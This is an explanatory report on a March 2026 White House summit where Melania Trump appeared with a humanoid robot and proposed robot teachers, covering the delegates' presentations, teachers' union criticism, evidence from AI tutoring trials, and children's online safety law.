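Melania Trump arrived at the roundtable on 25 March beside a humanoid robot, then suggested in a speech that such robots could one day teach children at home. Eight guests also spoke, mainly about keeping children safe online and giving them fairer access to technology. The robot attracted most of the attention, and the idea of a robot teacher started a public argument with American teachers' unions.

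According to the White House programme, only first spouses would attend, to compare their work for children and discuss "shared commitments". But a CNN report carried by WTOP (2026) stated that representatives of technology companies were also in the East Room. Nine people, including the host, had seats at the table, and the other guests were the audience.

### The robot in the East Room

The machine was Figure 03, which the Californian start-up Figure AI had introduced five months earlier. The Associated Press reported that the company markets it for household chores such as laundry, cleaning and washing dishes. San Francisco Download (2026) gave its price as about $25,000.

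The robot walked slowly along the red carpet with the first lady. She stopped at the door while it went round the table to the middle of the room and paused to scan the audience. In a female voice, it thanked her for the invitation, introduced itself and welcomed the guests in 11 languages. It walked back the way it had come, and the first lady then gave her speech.

The Washington Examiner's *‘Figure 03’ AI robot joins Melania Trump at White House summit* lists the languages as English, Bengali, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese, Hebrew, Slovene, Ukrainian and Georgian. Most matched delegations at the summit. Japanese was an odd choice, since Japan was not among the countries the first lady had greeted, and Polish was missing although Poland's first lady was at the table.

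CNN reported that the guests stood in silence, apparently stunned, and took photographs. East Wing Magazine's *The First Lady, a Robot and Global Calls for Caution* reported that they applauded the entrance; both accounts may be true.

Figure 03 crossed a room on two legs, steered around furniture, stopped in the right place and delivered a short speech. CNN called its walk tentative, but contrasted it with a Russian humanoid that had recently fallen over in front of an audience in Moscow. Neither CNN nor the Associated Press described the robot answering a question, handling an object or teaching anything.

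Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote afterwards that the robot had been "fully autonomous", according to San Francisco Download. In robotics this usually means that nobody is controlling the machine remotely. An autonomous robot can still deliver a scripted speech, and this speech was almost certainly written in advance, since it named the event and thanked the host.

Adcock also called Figure 03 the first humanoid robot in the White House. Gizmodo found one possible exception, President Reagan's Omnibot from almost 40 years earlier, but it is unclear whether Reagan ever took it to the White House. An Omnibot also has wheels instead of legs, so Adcock is probably right if a humanoid must be able to walk.

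### The case for "Plato"

The White House summarised the speech as three "pillars": AI that personalises learning, humanoid educators as "at-home tools for students", and technology and education as a driver of the American economy. The first lady connected them in roughly this way:

1. AI gives people access to centuries of human knowledge.
2. It will soon move from phones into humanoid robots, which can work in places made for people.
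3. A robot teacher, which she called "Plato", could therefore teach literature, science, art, philosophy, mathematics and history at home. It would always be patient and available, and would adapt to each child's pace, prior knowledge and "even emotional state".
4. Children would reason better and have more time for friends, sport and other interests.
5. The best-educated generation in the world would build new industries and create intellectual property, and the US economy would grow.

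Personalised teaching is the best-supported part of this argument, because AI tutors already exist and researchers have tested them in trials. The argument for moving from phones to robots is much weaker. Explaining philosophy does not require the arms and legs that a robot needs to do laundry in a house built for people. A tablet could provide the same library and patience, and adapt to a child's pace, at a small fraction of the price.

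A robot's body might still help with some kinds of teaching, such as showing a young child how to hold a pencil or do an experiment. The first lady gave no such example, and the robot beside her was not built for teaching. The education writer Joanne Jacobs noted in *Melania and the PlatoBot* that its makers designed it as a butler.

The first lady said that children would "predictably" develop deeper critical thinking, but cited no evidence. Their critical thinking could instead weaken if Plato simply supplied answers, because children learn to reason partly by struggling with a problem themselves. She had recognised this danger in January, when she told American children never to use AI as "a quick solution" or let it replace their "personal intelligence", according to remarks published by the White House. To enforce that advice, a good robot teacher would sometimes have to refuse to help.

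Similarly, children would gain the promised free time only if they learned the same material faster and their parents and schools did not fill the saved hours with more work.

She was most direct about the economy, telling her guests, "Although academia is interesting, business is compelling." In her view, companies should supply innovation, governments should provide scale, and capital markets should finance distribution. She compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution, the arrival of electricity, the race to the Moon and the birth of the internet.

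Apart from her request for legislation, she addressed safety in two sentences, saying that optimism about technology needed to be balanced with caution and that the safety of the next generation was "always paramount". She did not apply this caution to Plato. The robot would have to observe a child's emotional state to adapt to it, and parents would want to know who keeps that data and who is responsible if the robot gives harmful advice.

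### A global mission and American superiority

On the first day, Melania Trump had called the coalition a "new global alliance" for the progress of "our children", in remarks published by the White House. On the second day, she said that AI would help to lift "all economies", but she also wanted American children to become the most technologically fluent in the world. She said this would "secure long-term economic superiority" for the United States and give it control of intellectual property, which she called "arguably, the most important asset in the future".

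These aims are partly compatible. If AI improves schools everywhere, every member can become richer, and the United States can profit by selling the tools. But only one country can have the most fluent children. Members that rely on American products could also end up paying for intellectual property they had hoped their own young people would create.

Melania Trump told the visitors that AI might "reset the modern world order" and that their children must be ready "to ascend within this framework". She did not explain how the children could ascend if the United States controlled the most valuable asset. East Wing Magazine described a "stark contrast" between her outlook and smaller countries' worries about access, fairness and keeping human teachers central.

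### What the nine countries presented

The White House counted nine national presentations and named five of the countries: the United States, France, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco. The others were Panama, Sierra Leone, Malawi and Kosovo, whose delegates appear at the table in an Associated Press photograph. Polish Radio's *Poland's first lady speaks at White House event on children and tech* (2026) reported that eight guests had been invited to speak, which fits the total if the United States, as host, is the ninth.

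The White House described all nine as strategies for bringing technology into education. That is a poor description of the French one. Brigitte Macron, a former teacher, asked the table what everyone was doing to limit screens, and then proposed some strict rules, which East Wing Magazine reported:

- no screens for children under three in places such as nurseries, or in any public space;
- screens for children under six only when they are with an adult;
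- no mobile phones before the age of 13, even without internet access.

She said that France would ban phones in primary, middle and high schools from September, and that French schools would have compulsory classes on using social media. She said the best way forward was a return to books. The Washington Times (2026) reported that she also warned about deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people.

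Macron spoke soon after Trump had recommended a robot teacher, Plato, for the home. Macron wanted children to spend less time with devices, while Trump was proposing a new one for them. Their positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Macron's tightest limits concern very young children and Plato's subjects suit older ones. A talking robot also may not count as a screen.

Marta Nawrocka of Poland focused on equal opportunity. She said technology could give a child from a small town the same chances as one from a large city but, like Briceño and Prince-Drew the day before, warned that access was not enough. According to TVP Info, she wanted children to learn to think critically, use information and create content instead of only consuming it. Without those skills, she said, technology could increase inequality, so Poland had to invest in parents, children and teachers as well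 as infrastructure. She also asked developers to consider children's well-being when designing products.

The United Arab Emirates came closest to the host's view. Sheikha Alyazia bint Saif Al Nahyan said that her country was using AI to improve its education system. She proposed three principles for international cooperation: fair access to digital knowledge, skills such as critical thinking and creativity, and stronger partnerships with companies. The state news agency's account, published in Aletihad as *UAE reiterates commitment to inclusive digital future for children* (2026), does not describe a particular school programme. Her delegation included a minister of state and the chief executive of Core42, an Abu Dhabi cloud computing and AI company.

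She also put families first. The Emirates had made 2026 its "Year of the Family", and she described the family as children's main source of values and a way to balance openness to technology with cultural identity. In Trump's speech, by contrast, the home is mainly where Plato gives lessons.

Princess Lalla Hasnaa of Morocco warned that the gap between those who benefit from technology and those left behind would widen unless countries acted together. She promised that Morocco would strengthen its online protection platforms, broaden its digital literacy programmes and share with other African countries its experience of protecting children, according to The North Africa Post's *Princess Lalla Hasnaa Represents Morocco at ‘Fostering the Future Together’*.

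Maricel Cohen de Mulino of Panama said her country had passed a law in 2025 to protect children from cybercrime, and its National Assembly was considering a bill to reduce their exposure to harmful content on social media. University students had proposed the bill because they had grown up without such protection. Prindon Sadriu of Kosovo praised technology's potential for learning and imagination, but said children faced cyberbullying, exploitation and violations of privacy every day.

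Fatima Maada Bio of Sierra Leone described children with more basic problems. One was studying by candlelight, and another was walking miles to a classroom that might not have a teacher. The second example supports Zubaida Rahman's argument the day before for AI where trained teachers are scarce. But a humanoid is the wrong kind of AI for now, because a family without electricity could not charge one, and its $25,000 price is many times what most Sierra Leoneans earn in a year. A cheap phone with a solar charger would be more realistic.

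The North Africa Post lists Gertrude Mutharika of Malawi among the speakers but does not describe her presentation. After the roundtable, Melania Trump held a reception for the delegates. The Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen reported that the delegates closed the summit by reaffirming the importance of international cooperation.

### Why did teachers object?

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, a large union, criticised Melania Trump the next day. East Wing Magazine's *Teachers’ Union Leader Rebukes Melania Trump’s AI Advocacy* reported that Weingarten accused the first lady of suggesting that robots could replace teachers and of saying "the quiet part out loud". At a labour conference on AI, Weingarten called the White House event "every parent's nightmare".

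Weingarten's two main objections, in a statement reproduced in LaborPress' *Melania Trump is Pushing to Replace Teachers with Robots*, were that AI might be useful as a tool but could not replace the relationships and critical thinking that children need, and that the proposal would worsen the harm that screens do to young people. She wanted Congress and the president to set limits on technology instead of leaving the matter to "courts and juries". CBS News' *Melania Trump pitches robots as potential educators for American schoolchildren* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harmful and addictive products within hours of the speech.

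Weingarten (2026), in *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children*, gave examples of work she thought a robot could not do. A teacher in Minnesota keeps a beanbag chair in her classroom for a homeless pupil who sometimes needs a safe place to rest. Another, in Kansas, steps into the corridor to help a ten-year-old calm down so he can return to his lesson. These examples are persuasive because Plato, as Trump described it, would mostly supply knowledge and practice, which a hungry or frightened child may be unable to use.

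Weingarten also argued that the administration wanted to weaken public education and turn it into a source of profit for billionaires. The first lady's praise for business and for named companies makes the concern about profit reasonable. Weingarten's claim that the aim is a "docile generation" unlikely to challenge the government goes well beyond anything in the speech.

Her union does not oppose AI in schools. She praised a member who trains special education teachers to use it at the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the union set up with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI had also sent representatives to the summit. Her alternative was to spend money on smaller classes, counsellors and well-prepared teachers, and to use technology that adds to teachers' expertise.

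Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, was more measured. She wanted educators to lead decisions about AI, with strong safety and privacy protections, according to Particle.news' *Teachers’ Unions Denounce Melania Trump’s Humanoid Robot Push for Schools*. Her position would allow AI tutors if teachers chose them.

Senator Bernie Sanders rejected robot teachers and said society should treat human teachers better, Common Dreams reported. The American Bazaar (2026) quoted a social media user who asked where people would work. *Melania Trump Presents AI-Powered Educators at White House Summit* (2026), published on the higher-education site Minding the Campus, described the sight of the robot behind the first lady as chilling. Salon (2026) called the idea "a GOP proposal to replace human teachers with robots".

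Salon's description is inaccurate. The first lady asked people to imagine a robot educator in the home, and she proposed no law or programme to put one in a school. But CNN understood her to want robots permanently in classrooms, and her text made that misunderstanding easy. It never mentions human teachers, and it has the robot, Plato, teaching most of the school curriculum, which it says will give children more free time. Teachers had good reason to wonder what work would be left for them.

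### The first lady's reply and her supporters

Melania Trump responded on X two days after the speech. She wrote that children "can" develop deeper critical thinking "by using AI as a tool", having earlier said they "will" do so with Plato. She asked whether technology shouldn't help pupils whose families could not get a private tutor work on their weaknesses at home. She also said teachers were embracing AI and cited attendance at the White House's AI workshop, but that attendance does not show that schools wanted humanoids.

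She explained her position more fully in an opinion article, Fox News' *Melania Trump launches global coalition to empower children through AI, technology* (2026). She wrote that teachers would "remain the foundation of education" and that AI was "not intended to replace teachers with humanoids", but would give teachers current information and more time for mentoring. She told critics to stop "fearmongering about robots" and warned that American children would fall behind if the country limited AI in education while China adopted it aggressively.

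Her best argument was about fairness. She wrote that for generations only wealthier families could afford tutors, and that AI could now give every child personal help, including in remote places. This is a strong case for cheap tutoring software, if it works and children can get online, but a poor one for humanoids, which rich families would be able to buy long before anyone else.

The trade association NetChoice also supported the first lady, saying the coalition was "fundamentally redefining" how children prepare for a world of AI. It argued for AI in general rather than for a robot teacher.

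By the time of the opinion article, the two sides agreed more than their language suggested. Both Trump and Weingarten said that AI should support teachers, not replace them. They still disagreed about who should control it and whether additional money should be spent on software or staff.

The first lady continued to promote AI with some caution. In September she called for "vigilance" and said Americans needed to educate themselves about AI (Hays, 2026, *Melania Trump urges AI 'vigilance,' says Americans need to get educated*). Two months later she announced an initiative to encourage American students to use "super intelligence" to solve problems in their communities. *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (Giella, 2026) described the initiative as treating AI as a tool for expanding knowledge and opportunity.

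## Does research support the claims made for AI tutors?

Research supports part of what Melania Trump claimed about "Plato". In several controlled trials, pupils who used a carefully designed AI tutor with a teacher's guidance did better on later tests than pupils without AI. The evidence that AI deepens critical thinking is much weaker. Pupils who let a chatbot do their work often learn less.

She predicts that children will learn more, reason better on their own, and have more free time. These claims need separate tests, because a child with a chatbot can finish homework sooner and get better marks for it without learning anything. In the most useful trials, researchers choose at random who gets the AI and then test everyone without it.

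### Do pupils learn more?

The best-known warning comes from a trial in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes how nearly a thousand high-school pupils practised mathematics in three groups. One group used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, another used a version instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and the third had no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

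During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot got marks 48% higher than the group without AI, and those with the hint-giving version got marks 127% higher. In a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as that group, so the hints prevented the harm but did not measurably improve learning.

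According to PsyPost, most pupils with the plain chatbot just asked it for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but pupils could still copy from it, and they would have even less reason to check its work.

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria had a more positive result. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City. They chose participants by lottery from pupils who had volunteered. The participants, who were about 15, worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, for twelve 90-minute sessions in June and July 2024. A teacher supplied the opening prompt for each session, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor, and kept pupils on task.

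The lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than the pupils who had lost. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the gain would be about three marks. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of this size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

That is a large gain for six weeks. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 education trials in which the median effect was 0.10 standard deviations, and another review in which the average gain from human tutoring was 0.29. But the Nigerian test included questions on AI and digital skills, which the programme taught directly. The gain in English alone was about 0.23, and it was 0.21 on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole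 year's work.

De Simone and colleagues tested the programme as a package, including the teachers and the after-school sessions, so their result does not show how much the chatbot contributed. They equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is large partly because many pupils in poor schools learn little in a year. They also predict a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of the programme. That is speculative because it assumes that each extra session would help pupils as much as each of the first twelve did.

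Google and the learning platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors at five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Their paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. A pupil who got a maths question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a text chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote each one.

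Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with only a human tutor and 56.2% for those who had received a hint. The AI's lead over the human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 points better, but its lead over the hints is much more certain.

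The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts with little or no change, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. LearnLM was clearly a capable assistant to an expert, but no pupil used it unsupervised, the way children would use Plato at home. Eedi's *Launched* announced a second trial that would use a standardised test, with results due in summer 2026.

### Do newer models teach better?

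The best school result for a more recent model comes from Sierra Leone, whose first lady had told the roundtable about a classroom that might not have a teacher. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. From October to December 2025, half the classes used Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature in half their maths lessons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks, then Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three.

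The pupils in those classes gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large. Unlike in the Nigerian trial, the AI lessons replaced ordinary maths lessons, so extra teaching time cannot explain the gain. Teachers in both groups received the same training. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside organisation to write the tests and calculate the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

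Gains were much smaller in Tennessee, where it was mostly up to pupils to ask the AI for help. Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) studied 18 middle schools there from 2024 to 2026. They randomly assigned grades to use the practice site Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

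Pupils with access to Khanmigo gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Other research suggests that practising on Khan Academy without AI helps about as much, so Khanmigo may have added little. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

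Most pupils chose not to discuss their mistakes with Khanmigo, although during these lessons it was always patient and always available, the qualities the first lady praised in Plato. This is the clearest evidence against her use of the word "predictably" in the speech. Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned the site so that it starts automatically.

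University lecturers have had more success with tools they designed themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The lecturers' tools included exam-practice tutors, coaches that answered with questions, and role-plays with simulated clients. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of calculation. Almost all the courses were in applied science, technology and mathematics, including business subjects.

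The wider evidence is already more positive than negative, although Li and colleagues say their result contradicts the negative findings of other major studies. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier trials in which students took their tests without AI, and calculated an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

| Trial | AI and date of use | Effect on tests without AI | An average pupil moves from the 50th percentile to |
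| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey, plain chatbot | GPT-4, released in 2023 | −0.19 | 42nd |
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkey, hints | GPT-4, released in 2023 | −0.01 | 50th |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria, English only | Copilot with GPT-4, 2024 | 0.23 | 59th |
| *Teaching with Gemini*, Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, 2025 | 0.26 | 60th |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Khanmigo, 2024–26 | 0.06 to 0.08 a year | 52nd or 53rd |
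| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Various tools, 2025–26 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 60th to 63rd |

The effects are in standard deviations, and Contractor and Reyes converted those for Turkey. The table does not rank the models, because the pupils, subjects, tests and amounts of teaching all differed.

*StudentBench* (2026) tested the newest AI models over two months in summer 2026. Students took a practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, then spent an hour with a human or AI tutor and took a second test with different questions. Human and AI tutors produced equivalent gains, even though the AI worked from just two sets of instructions, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. But students at this level are already good at studying, and gains from an hour of tutoring may not last.

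Better models do not necessarily bring better results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of many earlier studies, found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though GPT-4 reasons better. This may be because the lessons rarely needed the extra ability. Both models are now old, so the finding is weak evidence about the best tutors of late 2026. But a more capable model alone would not have solved the problem in Tennessee, where pupils seldom asked for help.

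### Do pupils reason better without the AI?

Most of these trials tested knowledge of a subject rather than critical thinking in general. Contractor and Reyes came closer to testing critical thinking. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an analytical essay. About half were allowed to use AI, and those who did mostly chose GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A week later, everyone took another test and wrote another essay without AI.

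The students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the second test. Graders also rated their second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, with the largest improvement in the use of evidence and examples. This is encouraging, since weighing evidence is part of critical thinking. But both overall results fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and they cover only a week.

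How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked for explanations kept their lead on the test. Those who had the AI write for them submitted much better essays on the first day, but their advantage had gone a week later. This comparison is weaker than the main one because only a handful of students had the AI write for them, and they chose their own approach.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Participants given AI did better on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they could use it. Once they lost access, they did worse than participants who had worked without AI and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and miss the experience of working through difficulty.

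Hard problems usually take several attempts, so giving up sooner is a serious problem for anyone hoping to improve children's reasoning. Contractor and Reyes note that participants in these trials who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. Some of that gap may exist because more determined people prefer hints.

When Li and colleagues asked students what they had valued about their lecturers' AI tools, 49% of those who answered mentioned practice and exam preparation, while only 2% mentioned critical thinking. AI may well improve reasoning when a teacher designs the exercise for that purpose, but this evidence does not show that the improvement is predictable.

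### Do pupils gain free time?

AI can save study time without reducing learning, at least under good conditions. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, describes a trial with 194 physics undergraduates. Each took one lesson in a well-taught active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built on the same principles. They learned more in less time with the tutor. This trial is the best support for the first lady's third claim, although the students were at Harvard and were tested right after the lesson.

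Results are much worse when teenagers choose their own tools. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county over 30 months. After six months of using AI, pupils' homework scores were 18% higher, and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. The full damage to university entrance exam scores took about two years to appear.

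Strömberg and colleagues compared how pupils' results changed after the pupils started using AI with the results of classmates who never used it. They did not assign AI at random, so some pupils might have started using it just as they were losing interest in school, which would make AI look more harmful than it was.

The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. A drop of 1.4 standard deviations would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging several subjects makes the figure look larger, and that it is about half as big when measured against the spread of marks in one subject. That would still take the pupil to about the 24th percentile.

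The pattern in the data is more convincing than the exact figure. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that the AI did much of the work. The losses were concentrated among these pupils. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam results. The time saved was therefore often time that pupils would otherwise have spent learning.

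American data show a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues that the think tank FutureEd summarised, examined results from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of word problems that students answered correctly fell from about 80% to 60% on supervised placement tests but rose on unsupervised tests. Scores on graphing problems, which are harder to hand over to a chatbot, did not fall, so a general decline in mathematics is unlikely to explain the drop.

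### Hints, answers and teachers

The design of the tool explains some of the difference between good and bad results. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI as a tutor, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring the learners to take notes. Later test scores improved by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments, and the extra guidance made no clear difference in the other two.

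An AI tutor that withholds answers also has to keep pupils' attention and patience. In the British trial, human tutors most often edited LearnLM's messages because it kept asking questions after pupils had understood the point or become frustrated. The tutors stepped in before pupils lost interest. They also added personal touches, such as greeting a child they had helped before. A robot that could recognise a child's emotional state, as the first lady imagined, might learn to do some of this, but LearnLM needed people to do it.

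AI can also help the person teaching. FutureEd describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which gives human tutors suggestions during a lesson. Students whose tutors used it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for students of weaker and less experienced tutors. This supports Zubaida Rahman's hope that AI could help countries short of trained teachers.

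The trials therefore support both the teachers' unions' view that human supervision is valuable and the first lady's claim that AI can improve lessons. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, teachers chose the goals, started the conversations and kept pupils working, and the British tutors checked every message. No trial described here tested a child learning alone with an AI at home for months, which is what the speech proposed.

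### Which children benefit most?

Melania Trump's argument about fairness depends on the low cost of AI tutoring. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of their programme at about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. On price alone, a poor country could afford AI tutoring for many children who will never have a human tutor, if they have devices and an internet connection.

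Cheap AI tutoring may not close the gap between strong and weak pupils. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained more from Gemini. In Nigeria, every group benefited, but pupils with better earlier results and those from better-off families gained more. Girls there gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores.

A programming course in Taiwan that used an AI tutor showed the opposite pattern. Some students received problems in an order tailored to them, and others received a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Students from less elite schools seemed to gain more from the tailored order, according to The Hechinger Report. But all the students had volunteered for the course, and many already knew some coding, so their results are a poor guide to how struggling or reluctant pupils would respond.

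Most of these trials involved teenagers and university students, so researchers know less about young children. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework*, a conceptual paper on primary mathematics, mentions one promising study of an AI system for word problems. It also warns that primary pupils are still learning to judge their own understanding, so they may be especially likely to accept a chatbot's mistakes. Oreopoulos and Low describe a reading platform in American elementary schools that children used for only a few minutes a week. Human tutors persuaded them to use it more, but the children's reading did not improve.

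Several of Plato's subjects also lack good evidence. Most trials cover mathematics, programming, science or languages rather than the arts and humanities. Evidence on AI systems built for a particular curriculum is still sparse even in school science, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). The Chinese losses were largest in subjects such as politics and geography, so success in mathematics may not carry over to the humanities.

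### Would a robot teach better than a tablet?

Researchers have tested robots as teachers, mostly using small robots that gave short lessons on a narrow topic. In a 2018 review in *Science Robotics*, Tony Belpaeme and colleagues concluded that social robots could improve learning and, on restricted tasks, match human tutors. They attributed this largely to the robots' physical presence, and that finding is the best argument for giving Plato a body.

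A later trial casts doubt on that argument. In 2019 Paul Vogt and colleagues reported on 194 young Dutch children learning English words over seven lessons. Those who learned with a small humanoid robot and a tablet did about as well as those who used the tablet alone. The robot also acted out the meaning of words for some children, but the gestures did not help them learn more.

Neither work covered a full-sized walking humanoid with a modern language model, which could hold a much better conversation than those robots. Researchers could find out whether the body helps by giving one group of children an AI tutor in a robot and another group the same tutor on a tablet, then testing both groups without the tutor after a school year. The children with the robot would have to do far better to justify Figure 03's price.

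## How did the summit deal with children's safety online?

The summit set no common rules for children's online safety and left each country to choose its own protections. The subject had its own panel on 24 March, and delegates also raised it in other discussions. The main American protection the first lady could point to was the Take It Down Act, the 2025 law against sharing intimate images without consent. Her guests from the technology industry included four companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had questioned about chatbots and children. Juries ruled against one of them, Meta, on both days of the summit.

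### The online safety panel

Sara Netanyahu is the only safety panel speaker identified in published reports. She has long worked as a child psychologist in Jerusalem and described the anxiety and stress she had seen in young people during the war, according to JNS's *Sara Netanyahu calls for stronger child protections online at global summit* (2026). She said children could not navigate the digital world alone and needed "protection, guidance and a responsible adult".

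She also named personal abuse as a danger. She said her own sons had "endured shaming and violence" because their father was prime minister. Odisha Bytes' *Must Condemn Personal Attacks On Children In All Settings* quotes her asking leaders to condemn attacks on children "in any setting", in person or online.

Netanyahu's first remedy is sensible, especially for young children. But a parent cannot see why a platform recommends a particular video or stranger, and some children have no responsible adult to help them. Public condemnation is easy for leaders and probably does not deter anonymous harassers. In her reported remarks, Netanyahu asked nothing specific of the platform companies.

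FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the fullest argument about regulation that day, though it is unclear on which panel. Moms for Liberty, a conservative American group that campaigns for parents' rights, quotes him at length in *Putting Children First in the Age of AI*. He said that children needed different rules from adults, that their data could not become "grist for the digital mill", and that nobody should trade their safety for innovation. He also warned that broad or badly designed regulation could hold back innovation, restrict free expression and put officials in the place of parents.

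That position still leaves room for new laws. In June 2025 Ferguson asked Congress to make phone and online companies give parents tools for supervising their children, according to Mondaq's *What to Expect from the FTC in Youth Privacy and Online Safety*. Parents could then decide, for example, whether a child could have a social media account. The law would help children least if their parents lack the time or knowledge to use the tools.

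Slovenia's Aleš Musar recalled that people in the 1980s objected when professors began to require calculators but later accepted them. He thought AI was a far bigger change and wanted developers to build ethics into it from the start. "We only have one shot to get it right," he said. Education Secretary Linda McMahon called AI a useful tool that needed guardrails.

Moms for Liberty's representative had expected the day to be about competition in AI, but reported afterwards that every speaker had returned to protecting children. That was an exaggeration, since several delegates spoke mainly about laptops, curricula and government apps. The group also opposes using AI for psychological profiling, which is hard to reconcile with "Plato", the robot teacher that Melania Trump proposed the next day, because Plato would adjust its lessons to a child's emotional state.

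Speakers at the White House roundtable made some of the clearest demands for safety. Panama's Maricel Cohen de Mulino wanted the digital world designed "with the safety of children at the very center", East Wing Magazine reported. Brigitte Macron talked about regulating social media and its algorithms, as well as limiting screens. Marta Nawrocka of Poland called for "education, support and responsibility" so that parents and teachers could guide children, according to Polish Radio. A later coalition conference in Warsaw is also about online safety.

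### What does the Take It Down Act require?

The first lady campaigned for the Act on Capitol Hill in March 2025, where she joined Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Maria Salazar to meet victims and urge the House of Representatives to pass the bill, according to the White House's *Readout from First Lady Melania Trump’s Roundtable Discussion on Online Protection* (2025). The Senate had already approved it. The president signed it on 19 May 2025.

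The Act has a criminal part and a part for platforms. The criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly publishes the banned images, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, explain. The second part covers websites, apps and other services where users post content, and works as follows:

1. A person who finds an intimate image of herself asks the platform to remove it.
2. If the request is valid, the platform has 48 hours to take down the image and any identical copies it knows about.
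3. If the platform does nothing, or has no process for such requests, she can complain to the FTC.
4. The FTC can investigate and seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

The 48-hour duty began on 19 May 2026, eight weeks after the summit, because platforms had been given a year to prepare. The week before, Ferguson reminded 15 companies of it by letter, according to the FTC (2026). They included Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, all of which had links to the summit. The agency opened a complaints website the day the duty took effect, and Ferguson credited the first lady's "dedication" for the new protection.

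After enforcement began, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. It told them that they seemed to have no process for victims to request removal, but that this was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with instructions for victims whose requests had gone unanswered.

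The FTC says in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it is investigating violations, but it does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December 2026. Platforms may be complying, or cases may be under way in private. Figures on complaints and on how many images platforms removed within 48 hours would help distinguish these explanations.

The penalty also depends on how the FTC counts violations. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored a thousand could owe about $53 million. That would ruin a small forum, but Meta earns more than that in a few hours.

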